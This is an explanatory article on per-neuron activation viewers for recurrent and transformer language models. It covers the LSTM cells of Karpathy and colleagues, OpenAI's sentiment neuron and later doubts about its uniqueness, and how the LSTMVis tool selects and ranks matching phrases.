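# Per-neuron activation viewers for recurrent and transformer language models

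## What a neuron activation viewer shows

A per-neuron activation viewer is a tool for inspecting a language model one neuron at a time. A neuron is a unit that outputs a single number, its activation, at each point in a text. The viewer either colours a passage according to the neuron's activation at each point or lists the passages where the activation was highest. Researchers have used such displays since at least 2015, first for recurrent networks and later for transformers, the design behind most current language models. They usually want to work out what a neuron detects, such as an open quotation mark or a plural noun.

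### Predicting the next token

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token may be a character, a word or part of a word, depending on the model. After "The parents", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Training on a very large amount of text adjusts the model's weights so that the token that actually came next gets more probability. The model writes text by repeating this prediction, adding one token each time.

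The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which successive layers transform. A matrix then turns the last vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A viewer shows numbers from the layers between the first vector and the last.

In their course notes, *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) calculate the activation of a neuron with three inputs: 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Its weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so the weighted sum is 0.666. The activation function, ReLU, changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the same toy layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its weighted sum is about −3.02, so its activation is zero.

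### Neurons in a recurrent network

A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each position to the next. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give the update rule, which for a network with a single layer comes to

$$h_t = \tanh\left(W \begin{pmatrix} x_t \\ h_{t-1} \end{pmatrix}\right)$$

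Here $x_t$ encodes the current token, $h_{t-1}$ is the state from the previous position, and $W$ is a matrix of learned weights that is the same at every position. The tanh function maps each coordinate separately to a value between −1 and 1. Each coordinate of $h_t$ is one neuron.

Because the state feeds back into itself, a neuron's activation at the two-hundredth token can depend on the third token. A recurrent neuron can therefore act as a memory, for example by switching on at an opening quotation mark and staying on until the closing one. The LSTM, the recurrent network that early viewers mostly displayed, has a second vector for memory, the cell state, which learned gates preserve or overwrite. A viewer can display either vector. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), who built the interactive viewer *LSTMVis*, found the cell states easier to work with.

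### Neurons in a transformer

In a transformer, each position has its own vector, called the residual stream, rather than a recurrent state passed from one position to the next. This vector is a running sum across the layers, and each layer adds to it twice. First, attention adds information from other positions, in most language models only earlier ones. Then the MLP, which contains the neurons, processes each position separately and adds its output.

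Write $r$ for the residual stream at one position as it enters an MLP layer (most models rescale it first). Each neuron in the layer has two learned vectors, $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$, both as long as $r$. What the neuron adds to the stream is

$$\mathrm{Act}(w_{in} \cdot r)\; w_{out}$$

The dot product $w_{in} \cdot r$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and sums the results, so it is large when $r$ points in the same direction as $w_{in}$. Act is the activation function, either ReLU or a smoother function such as GELU. A viewer displays the neuron's activation, which is the single number $\mathrm{Act}(w_{in} \cdot r)$. The neuron moves the stream in the direction of $w_{out}$, and the activation determines how far.

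In Feucht and Bau's toy neuron, the three inputs correspond to $r$ and the weights to $w_{in}$. If $w_{out}$ is (0, 3, −1), an activation of 0.666 adds roughly (0, 2, −0.67) to the stream. A neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing, whatever its $w_{out}$. The layer's output is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons, plus a constant term in some models. Many newer models have a gated activation, which also uses a second input vector.

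In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) described the two vectors as a key and a value. They found that keys correlate with recognisable patterns in text and that values, particularly in the upper layers, favour tokens likely to come right after those patterns. This finding is a large part of the reason to expect a transformer neuron's page to show anything understandable.

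Usage of the word "neuron" varies. In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) apply it to any single dimension of any component's output, including each of the 768 numbers that a layer of the BERT model passes on. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses it only for values that come directly out of an elementwise nonlinearity. Viewers for transformers mostly display neurons in this narrower sense, the hidden units of the MLP layers.

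### One table and three ways to display it

If you run a text through a model and record every neuron's activation at each token, you get a table with a row for each token and a column for each neuron. The invented example below has six tokens and three neurons.

| Position | Token | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | said | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
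| 3 | ( | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | quietly | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | ) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 6 | no | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Colouring a text by one neuron uses a single column of activations. For neuron A, the opening bracket and "quietly" are dark and everything else is pale. This suggests that A tracks being inside brackets, but with only one pair of brackets in the text, A might equally respond to stage directions or to whatever follows "said". In a model that works from left to right, the 1.8 at the opening bracket cannot depend on the closing bracket, which comes later. Sajjad and colleagues class this kind of display as local because it is used to interpret a neuron on a particular example, and the neuron's role over a large corpus may differ.

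Another display shows many columns for the same text, so that a user can see which neurons are active together. With a cut-off at 1.0, neuron A is on at positions 3 and 4, neuron B at 2 and 4, and C never. A and B are on together only at "quietly", which neither column shows alone. If the display is a grid of colours, it can mislead because users see shapes across neighbouring columns, although the order of the columns is arbitrary. Strobelt and colleagues dropped such a grid from an early prototype partly because it stressed an order that the model does not use. The colour scale can also mislead, because neurons differ in their usual level and spread. Wilam (2026) points out in *Calibrated concept profiles* that one neuron may sit near 0 and another near 3, and one may vary by tenths and another by tens. A single colour scale for all the columns makes small variations hard to see, while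 a separate scale for each would make neuron C's 0.6 look as dark as neuron B's 2.1.

The remaining display covers a whole dataset instead of a single text. For each neuron, it takes the highest value in every passage, ranks the passages by that value and keeps the top few. In the table, neuron B peaks at 2.1, on "said". If B reaches 3.4 in a second passage and 0.2 in a third, a list of the top two has the second passage first and this one after it. In a dataset of millions of passages, a peak of 2.1 may not make the list, and the 1.2 on "quietly" is even less likely to. The user sees only the top of the neuron's range, and the results depend on which dataset was chosen.

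Tables for real models are far too big to read in full. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each. With one column per neuron, its table has about 459,000 columns, so a text of a thousand tokens fills about 459 million cells.

### Why single neurons are a plausible unit

A layer's activations form a vector, whose coordinates depend on the choice of axes. Nothing about the vector itself favors one set of axes over another. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why the coordinates a model uses could still mean something. The activation function acts on each coordinate separately, which singles out one set of axes, called a privileged basis.

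Rotating the axes just before the activation function changes the model, as an example with two neurons shows. If their weighted sums are 1 and −1, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The same reasoning applies to recurrent networks, since tanh also acts on each coordinate separately.

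Layers read from and write to the residual stream through matrices, which can absorb a rotation. Rotating $r$ and $w_{in}$ together leaves their dot product unchanged, so every neuron keeps its activation while every coordinate of the stream changes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* on a 200-million-parameter model, after replacing its normalisation step with one that rotation does not affect. A random rotation changed the test loss, which was about 3.02, by less than changing the random seed at the start of training does.

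Trained models don't fully fit this theory. In the same experiments, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual stream coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. The researchers suspected that Adam, the training algorithm, was the cause, because it scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that rotating the parameters before training and undoing the rotation afterward doesn't change the resulting model under plain gradient descent, but does under Adam.

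There is some direct evidence that the choice of axes matters. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units in Llama-3.1-8B that preserve its choice between singular and plural verbs when every other unit in the comparison is held at its average value. The sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of MLP output coordinates, where the $w_{out}$ vectors have already mixed the neurons together. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains this difference, but the test covers only one grammatical task with simple sentence templates.

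A privileged basis makes it plausible, but does not guarantee, that a neuron represents one thing. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

### Activation and effect

All three displays use $\mathrm{Act}(w_{in} \cdot r)$, and none uses $w_{out}$. They show a correlation between a neuron's activation and some text, but not how the neuron affects the prediction. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats these as two different functions to explain, one from the input to the neuron's activation and the other from the activation to the model's output.

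The text that activates a unit can differ from the text the unit promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but makes the model favour the concept of war when turned up. The concepts are related, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but someone who saw only the top passages would label the unit "business competition" and miss its effect on the output. Across neurons and other internal units in four models, descriptions written from top-activating text were generally better than output-based descriptions at capturing what activates a unit, but worse at capturing how it affects generated text.

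A viewer can also show part of a neuron's effect on the model's predictions with little computation. Multiplying the neuron's output weights $w_{out}$ by the model's final scoring matrix gives a list of the tokens that the neuron directly promotes or suppresses. This works less well for neurons in early layers, whose output passes through many other layers before it reaches the prediction.

Stronger evidence requires an intervention, such as setting the activation to zero and measuring how the prediction changes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used interventions to test explanations that GPT-4 had written from text that activated the neurons, and found little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal effects the explanations implied.

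Even a correct label may give little indication of how much one neuron matters. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, spread over six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing all six disrupts most predictions after "an", but removing any one of them does almost no damage. Most predictions stay nearly intact when all 86,016 neurons in those layers are removed except these six and four others that rank among the most important on more than 20% of prompts in general.

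## Colouring characters by LSTM cell: Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015)

It is possible to set an LSTM's weights by hand so that one cell tracks whether the text is inside quotation marks. Karpathy and colleagues noted in 2015 that training is only approximate and might never reach that solution. To their knowledge, nobody had found such a cell in a network trained on real data. They looked for some by colouring each character of a text according to a cell's activation.

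### The models and their training text

They picked one text with little formal structure, Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, and one with a great deal, source code from the Linux kernel. The novel is almost entirely plain English and has 3,258,246 characters. They shuffled the source files and joined them into a text of 6,206,996 characters. Each token was a single character, with 87 different ones in the novel and 101 in the code.

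On each text they trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler gated design), with one, two or three layers. The one-layer LSTMs had 64, 128, 256 or 512 cells, giving roughly 50,000, 130,000, 400,000 or 1.3 million parameters, and they sized the other models to match these parameter counts. LSTMs and GRUs predicted clearly better than plain recurrent networks. Two layers generally beat one, but adding a third gave mixed results. The cells they later displayed come from the best LSTM for each text.

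### How an LSTM cell holds a value

A plain recurrent network recomputes its whole state at every position, so a value rarely survives unchanged for long. The cell state $c_t$ of an LSTM can keep one much longer. For one layer, leaving out constant terms, the equations are

$$\begin{pmatrix} i \\ f \\ o \\ g \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma \\ \sigma \\ \sigma \\ \tanh \end{pmatrix} W \begin{pmatrix} x_t \\ h_{t-1} \end{pmatrix}$$

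$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g$$

$$h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, so each cell has its own three gates. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old value stays, the input gate $i$ sets how much of the new candidate $g$ goes in, and the output gate $o$ sets how much of the result reaches the rest of the network. When $f$ is 1 and $i$ is 0, the cell keeps its value.

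Here is an invented quote cell with weights set by hand. Let $q$ be 1 when the current character is a quotation mark and 0 otherwise, and let $h$ be the cell's output at the previous character. The same straight mark opens and closes a quotation, so the gates need $h$ as an input to distinguish an opening mark from a closing one.

- Forget gate: $f = \sigma(7 - 12q)$
- Input gate: $i = \sigma(-7 + 12q - 16h)$
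- Candidate: $g = \tanh(3q)$
- Output gate: $o = \sigma(5)$, about 0.99 throughout

| Character | $f$ | $i$ | $g$ | $c_t$ | $\tanh(c_t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| space | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| " | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| N | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| o | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| " | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| space | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

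The forget gate clears the cell at every quotation mark. At an opening mark, $h$ is 0, so the input gate opens and the cell switches on. At a closing mark, $h$ is about 0.75, which lowers the input gate's sum from 5 to about −7, so the input gate stays shut and the cell ends up near zero.

### What the colours stand for

Karpathy and colleagues displayed a cell by colouring each character according to $\tanh(c_t)$, from red at −1 to blue at +1. In the invented example, the opening mark and the two letters would be fairly blue and the rest would be in the middle of the scale. Because tanh flattens out at large values, the display barely distinguishes a cell state of 3 (0.995) from one of 6 (0.99999), so a cell that keeps counting upwards can look like one that has switched on.

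The colour also leaves out the output gate, so it shows what the cell is storing rather than what the rest of the network receives. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, a blog post from the same spring, coloured some of its examples by the hidden state $h_t$, which includes the gate's effect. If the output gate in the example were at 0.1, the letters inside the quotation would have a value of 0.76 in the paper's display and 0.08 in the blog's. Blue marks the highest values in the paper but the lowest in those examples from the blog.

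### The cells they found

In *War and Peace*, one cell acts as a line-length counter, starting high after each line break and falling slowly with each character until the next break. A forget gate held slightly below 1 would be enough to produce this. At 0.98, about a quarter of the starting value is left after 70 characters, roughly the length of a line in the file. Another cell turns on inside quotations. In the Linux code, Karpathy and colleagues found cells that turn on inside the brackets after an "if", or inside comments and strings, and one whose value rises with indentation depth.

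The quote cell in their picture stays on for about 230 characters. Training worked back from each error through at most 100 characters, so a mistake at the closing mark could not directly adjust how the network had handled the opening mark. Karpathy, Johnson and Li hypothesised that such cells first develop on shorter quotations and then generalise. The gate equations make this plausible, because nothing in them depends on how long the quotation has lasted. The invented cell above would still be at 0.66 after 230 characters, using the same weights that carried it across two letters.

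The blog post has further examples from a network trained on Wikipedia's raw markup. One neuron's activation is high inside web addresses and low outside them. Another neuron turns on inside the double square brackets that mark a link, but only after the second opening bracket. Karpathy guessed that a separate neuron counts the brackets. In another example, a neuron's activation changes almost linearly from the start of the link to its end, which might give the network a measure of its position in the link.

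### How often the gates are open or shut

Pictures of single cells depend on which cells someone picks, but the paper also reports statistics on all the gates of a network. Karpathy and colleagues counted a gate as left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9, then measured the fraction of time each gate spent in each state on test text.

Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells rarely lost much of their value in one step. No forget gate was consistently below 0.1, so no cell ignored its past entirely. The gates in the first layer spent far less time at either extreme than those in the higher layers. Karpathy, Johnson and Li found this difference in all their models but could not explain it.

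The 0.9 threshold is a loose test of long memory. A forget gate that stays at 0.95 counts as saturated, yet it halves the stored value about every 14 characters unless the input gate adds to it. Holding a value for 230 characters requires a forget gate closer to 0.999. The statistics support the idea that many cells carry information forward, but they don't show how far, or what the information is.

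No output gate was consistently open or shut either. Every cell therefore has stretches of text where the value it stores differs from the value it passes on, and where the paper's display would differ from the blog's.

### What the comparison with n-gram models adds

An n-gram model predicts the next character from counts of which characters followed the same short stretch of text in training, and it can't use anything before that stretch. Karpathy and colleagues compared their networks with an n-gram model that used the previous 20 characters. If the networks did better on characters that depend on more distant text, that would suggest they had a longer memory.

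The best LSTM had a test loss of 1.082 on *War and Peace*, against 1.195 for the 20-character n-gram model. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 0.34 and 0.30 for the correct character. On the Linux code, the losses were 0.840 and 0.889. The n-gram file was 3 gigabytes and the largest network 11 megabytes. These average losses are only weak evidence of long memory in the LSTM, partly because the n-gram model's smoothing method was designed for words rather than characters.

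The workshop version of the paper by Karpathy and colleagues lists the characters on which the LSTM most outperformed a model with 20 characters of context. In *War and Peace*, the line break, the space and the quotation mark top the list. In the Linux code, the list includes closing braces, brackets and tabs. Line breaks come about every 70 characters, so 20 characters of context are usually not enough to predict one. A closing brace in C code can be hundreds of characters from its opening brace. When the two were within 20 characters, the LSTM was only slightly better. Its advantage grew until the distance reached about 60 characters, then slowly shrank.

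These results cover the whole test set and do not depend on anyone's choice of cell. They make it much more likely that the line-length and quote cells reflect something the network does, because it is better at predicting exactly the characters such cells would help with. But they measure the network as a whole, and Karpathy and colleagues did not disable the line-length cell to see whether line breaks became harder to predict, so other cells may have carried the same count.

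Long-range memory also accounted for only a small part of the larger models' improvement. On the *War and Peace* test text, the best LSTM made about 140,000 errors, meaning cases where it gave the correct character a probability below 0.5, while the best of the smallest LSTMs made about 184,000. A model using nine characters of context or fewer could have fixed about 36,000 of the 44,000 errors that the larger model avoided.

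*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) ran causal tests on similar behaviour in a transformer, studying how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model's count of characters in the current line followed a curve through six dimensions of the residual stream, rather than a single coordinate. Removing those dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break, and replacing the stored count with a different count changed where the model broke the line. A viewer that colours text by one coordinate at a time would show only fragments of that curve. An LSTM may well count differently, so the result doesn't show that the 2015 cell was mislabelled.

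*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a simpler mechanism for handling quotation marks, found in a transformer trained to have very few nonzero weights. The model chooses the mark that closes a string in code using 12 nodes and 9 connections. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, two MLP neurons produce one signal for any quotation mark and another for whether it is single or double. Attention later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, so no neuron has to stay on throughout the string the way the LSTM cell does.

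### How many cells were readable

The paper calls its pictures "several examples of cells with interpretable activations", but gives no count of the cells inspected and no rule for which ones qualified. In the blog post, Karpathy said he had picked out the four Wikipedia neurons because he thought they were interesting or interpretable, and that many others were not. He wrote that about 5% of the cells in a further set of pictures had learned "quite interesting" and interpretable algorithms, while a large portion did nothing he could interpret. He also called many of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy", since the hidden state is large and spreads information over many neurons.

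In a layer of 512 cells, 5% would be about 26. The 5% figure is an informal estimate, so it can't show whether readable cells become more or less common in larger models or higher layers. It also doesn't explain what the other 95% do. They may be unimportant, or they may store most of what the network uses in a form that colouring one cell at a time does not reveal. Strobelt and colleagues also found single readable units to be rare in their own text models when using LSTMVis, apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas.

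The paper also doesn't measure how reliable each label is. Someone who looks through hundreds of cells with dozens of possible patterns in mind will find some that fit a given passage by chance. A short program could have checked the quote cell by marking every character as inside or outside a quotation and comparing the marks with the cell's value across the whole test set. The duration of 230 characters makes coincidence unlikely for that cell, but it doesn't show how often the cell fails elsewhere.

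### The sentiment neuron

Two years later, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, by Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) at OpenAI, reported a neuron that tracks sentiment. They trained a single-layer network with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text, without labelling which reviews were positive. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant whose recurrent weights depend on the current input. It predicted one byte at a time, which in English is nearly always one character. Training took about a month on four graphics processors.

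OpenAI's researchers found the sentiment neuron through a classifier rather than by browsing. They ran each labelled review through the network, took the tanh of the final cell states and trained a logistic regression on those 4,096 values to predict whether the review was positive. A penalty during training pushed unhelpful weights to zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and that one of them was highly predictive by itself.

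A simple threshold on that one unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, and using all 4,096 units raised this to 92.88%. Radford and colleagues took the small gap to suggest that the unit held almost all the sentiment information the model had kept. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of labelled sentences from film reviews, the full set of units reached 91.8%, ahead of the previous best of 90.2%.

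They also coloured reviews character by character, with red for negative values and green for positive ones. Words such as "best" and "horrendous" shift the colour sharply. OpenAI pointed out that the value also changes at the ends of sentences and phrases. In a sentence about something that "got lost in the film", it falls after "lost" and falls further at the end, though "in the film" expresses no sentiment. The six reviews displayed in the paper came from a group of 100 chosen for high contrast, so they show the neuron at its clearest. The accuracy figures also cover ordinary reviews.

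Radford and colleagues' most important advance on the 2015 work was to hold the neuron at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated new reviews. The network produced enthusiastic reviews at +1 and complaints about broken products and wasted money at −1. Some negative samples still included praise, such as "Great little item", perhaps because the training text had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Radford and colleagues printed a handful of random samples and did not measure how often the text matched the setting, but the test still shows that the neuron affects what the network writes.

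They described the neuron as a scaled-up example of the quote and line-position cells. They did not know why sentiment had ended up in a single unit, but suggested that LSTM gates, which act on each coordinate separately, may encourage it. The network performed less well on text other than short product and film reviews. On Yelp reviews of businesses, it reached 95.22% accuracy with the full training set, slightly below the 95.64% of a classifier that used counts of short phrases. They thought the network relied mainly on the last few sentences of a long document.

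### Doubts about how special the neuron is

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether the sentiment neuron was necessary. They trained classifiers on all the units of the released network, on all but the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone. The table shows the percentage of texts each classifier labelled correctly.

| Dataset | All units | Without the neuron | Neuron alone |
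|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB film reviews | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and accuracy on the Treebank rose slightly. Some other single neurons were nearly as accurate. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons, and most of the classifiers built on these sets did better on the Treebank than the sentiment neuron alone.

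This undercuts the inference from the original comparison. One unit that does nearly as well as all 4,096 is almost sufficient, but other units may hold the same information, and here they did. The result from the random sets is less damaging, because each set gives the classifier a hundred numbers to combine instead of one. It is still unusual for a single unit to reach 88.52%.

The deletion test also does not contradict the generation test. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each deletion, so it could use whatever information was left. They did not remove the neuron while the network was generating text. A neuron can strongly influence the text a network generates even when a classifier can predict sentiment from the other units.

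When they trained the network again, it also developed a strongly predictive sentiment neuron, but with the opposite sign, so high values meant negative sentiment. The same colour in a viewer can therefore mean opposite things in two trained networks.

They also found that the final cell states depend heavily on how a text ends. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of each Treebank test sentence cut the accuracy of the classifier that uses all units from 91.76% to 52.17%, and adding "Terrible" cut it to 72.16%. When they averaged the cell states over the whole sentence, accuracy stayed at about 89% in both cases.

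## LSTMVis: searching for text with the same pattern of active units

Karpathy and colleagues coloured a text by one cell at a time, so they first had to find cells worth looking at. *Visual Analysis of Hidden State Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) describes LSTMVis, a tool in which the user starts by picking a phrase instead. The user sees which hidden units (the neurons of a recurrent network) are active throughout the phrase, then searches a large dataset for other places where the same units are active. If the phrase is a noun phrase and most of the results are too, the shared units may be related to noun phrases.

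Researchers already knew that recurrent networks could count brackets and match quotation marks. The Harvard group wanted to know whether the networks also learn phrases, grammar or topics without being explicitly taught them. They released LSTMVis in 2016, and Strobelt and colleagues published a revised account in a visualisation journal in 2018. The group built LSTMVis mainly for people who design or train networks and can read a plot of hidden states.

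### A line for each unit

The usual picture of a hidden state was a heatmap, with a row for each unit, a column for each word and a colour for each value. Strobelt and colleagues objected that the order of the rows is arbitrary, and that colour is a poor way to show the values, the most important information in the heatmap, because people judge position more accurately than hue. The grid also becomes unwieldy as the number of units grows.

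LSTMVis has a line chart instead. The words run along the horizontal axis, and each unit has its own line, whose height at each word is the unit's value after the network reads that word. Renumbering the units leaves the chart unchanged. But a layer of 300 units gives 300 overlapping lines, many close to zero, so the full chart is hard to read without a way to select lines.

In an early prototype, users picked lines by marking a range of values on the vertical axis at each word. This was tedious for long phrases and distracted users from the text. The final design uses one threshold for all units, and users select the words directly.

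### From a phrase to a set of units

The user drags across a range of words and sets a threshold $\ell$. A unit is "on" at a word if its value there is at least $\ell$. LSTMVis selects the units that are on at every word in the range. The user can also require them to be off at the word just before the range, just after it, or both.

Strobelt and colleagues demonstrate this with the phrase "a little prince", which has "of" before it and a full stop after it. They start with a threshold of 0.3 and then raise it to 0.6. The example below follows the same steps with made-up values.

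| Unit | of | a | little | prince | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

At a threshold of 0.3, units 1 to 6 are on throughout "a little prince". Unit 7 is not, because it drops to 0.1 at "little". Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes unit 6. Requiring units to be off before the phrase removes unit 4, which was already on at "of". Requiring them to be off at the full stop as well removes unit 5, leaving units 1, 2 and 3.

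The two "off" conditions exclude units that are on for some longer-lasting reason. A unit that stays on for a whole paragraph would pass the threshold test for any phrase in it.

When the threshold $\ell$ is positive, the selection also misses units that mark noun phrases by going strongly negative, because "on" means a value of at least $\ell$.

### How the search ranks its matches

Call the selected set $\mathcal{S}_1$. A candidate match is any range of text in the dataset, from position $a$ to position $b$. For each candidate, LSTMVis collects the units that are on throughout it:

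$$\mathcal{S}_2 = \{c : h_{t,c} \geq \ell \ \text{ for all } \ a \leq t \leq b\}$$

Here $h_{t,c}$ is the value of unit $c$ at position $t$. If the user required the units to be off before the phrase, $\mathcal{S}_2$ includes only units with $h_{a-1,c} < \ell$. If the user required them to be off after the phrase, the same condition applies at position $b+1$.

Candidates with the largest overlap, $|\mathcal{S}_1 \cap \mathcal{S}_2|$, come first. Ties go to the candidate with the smaller union, $|\mathcal{S}_1 \cup \mathcal{S}_2|$, which has fewer units outside $\mathcal{S}_1$ because $\mathcal{S}_1$ is the same for every candidate. The last tiebreak is the length, $b - a$, which as written puts the longer range first.

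Suppose that the search for units 1, 2 and 3 turns up five candidates.

| Rank | Candidate | $\mathcal{S}_2$ | Overlap | Extra units | $b-a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the old king | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | a very small boat | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | an answer | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | went to bed | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | some bread | 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

"Went to bed" ranks above "some bread", although its set of active units is much less like the selected set. Extra active units affect the ranking only when the overlap is equal, so a stretch of text where nearly every unit is active can outrank one that has few extra units but lacks just one of the selected units.

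The "off" conditions also affect which ranges can rank highly. Without them, a shorter range always has at least as much overlap as a longer one that contains it, because any unit that is on throughout "the old king" is also on at "old" alone. When the conditions are applied, "old" alone has no overlap with the selection, because units 1, 2 and 3 are still on at the words either side. The search then looks for a range that starts where the units turn on and ends where they turn off.

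A dataset of a million words has about 500 billion possible ranges, too many to score. LSTMVis therefore considers only ranges in which some minimum number of the selected units are on. It finds them quickly by storing each unit's record as a series of on and off stretches rather than as separate values.

LSTMVis shows the top 50 matches, one per row, and shades each word by how many of the selected units are active at that word. It can also show annotations such as parts of speech, which help the user see whether the matches share a grammatical pattern. The tool ranks matches without a similarity cutoff, so it can show 50 rows even when nothing in the dataset closely resembles the selection, and the user has to check the overlap counts.

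### Brackets, phrases and chords

Strobelt and colleagues first tried LSTMVis on a language where they knew what the network had to learn. It contains only brackets and the digits 0 to 4. Brackets must match and can nest at most four deep, and each digit must equal the nesting level at its position, as in "0 ( 1 ( 2 2 ) 1 )". They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units to predict the next symbol.

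The lines in the chart moved mostly at brackets. Selecting "( 4", the start of a stretch at the fourth nesting level, picked out several units. These units were also on in other stretches at that level, such as "( 4 4 4". They were also on for an empty pair of brackets, which suggests that they tracked depth and not just the digit 4. The search then returned fourth-level stretches of different lengths.

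For real text, LSTMVis used the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles with grammatical annotations, and an LSTM with two layers and 650 hidden units. In one search, the selected phrase was "a very marked improvement", and the units had to turn off when the network read "improvement". The matches were all noun phrases, and they began with different words. Selecting "has invited", with no condition on what followed, returned verb phrases. Other noun phrases and openings of verb phrases gave the same results.

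Strobelt and colleagues wrote that they could not confirm or deny such a hypothesis with the tool alone, so they checked this one outside it. They computed the set $\mathcal{S}_1$ for every multi-word noun phrase and verb phrase in the annotated part of the corpus. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, and plotted the result. Noun phrases and verb phrases fell into separate regions.

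This is better evidence than the matches, because it covers all the phrases rather than a few hand-picked ones, and the analysis didn't use the grammatical labels. It doesn't establish that the network represents phrases as such. Noun phrases and verb phrases consist of different kinds of words, so units that respond to individual words might produce a similar plot. Running the same analysis on the input word vectors for comparison would have helped to separate the two explanations.

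The last example used an LSTM trained on about 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs to predict the next chord. Single units turned on at the start of a standard progression and stayed on until it resolved, even when its length varied. One unit followed I–V–vi–IV, where the numerals give each chord's position in the key, and another followed I–vi–IV–V, which is common in songs of the 1950s.

Strobelt and colleagues attribute the difference from text, where few single units were readable, to the chords' more regular long-term structure. Quotes and brackets, which were among the exceptions in text, are also somewhat regular, since each one that opens should eventually close. If this explanation is right, the cells that Karpathy and colleagues displayed came from the part of language where looking at one unit at a time works best.

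### Limits and use

Even with one line per unit, models with more than 500 hidden units, including the Penn Treebank model, were hard to analyse as a whole. Strobelt and colleagues tested automatic ways to reduce the number of lines, such as dimensionality reduction and pruning, but left them out because they broke the display's direct connection to the data, which made the results harder to interpret.

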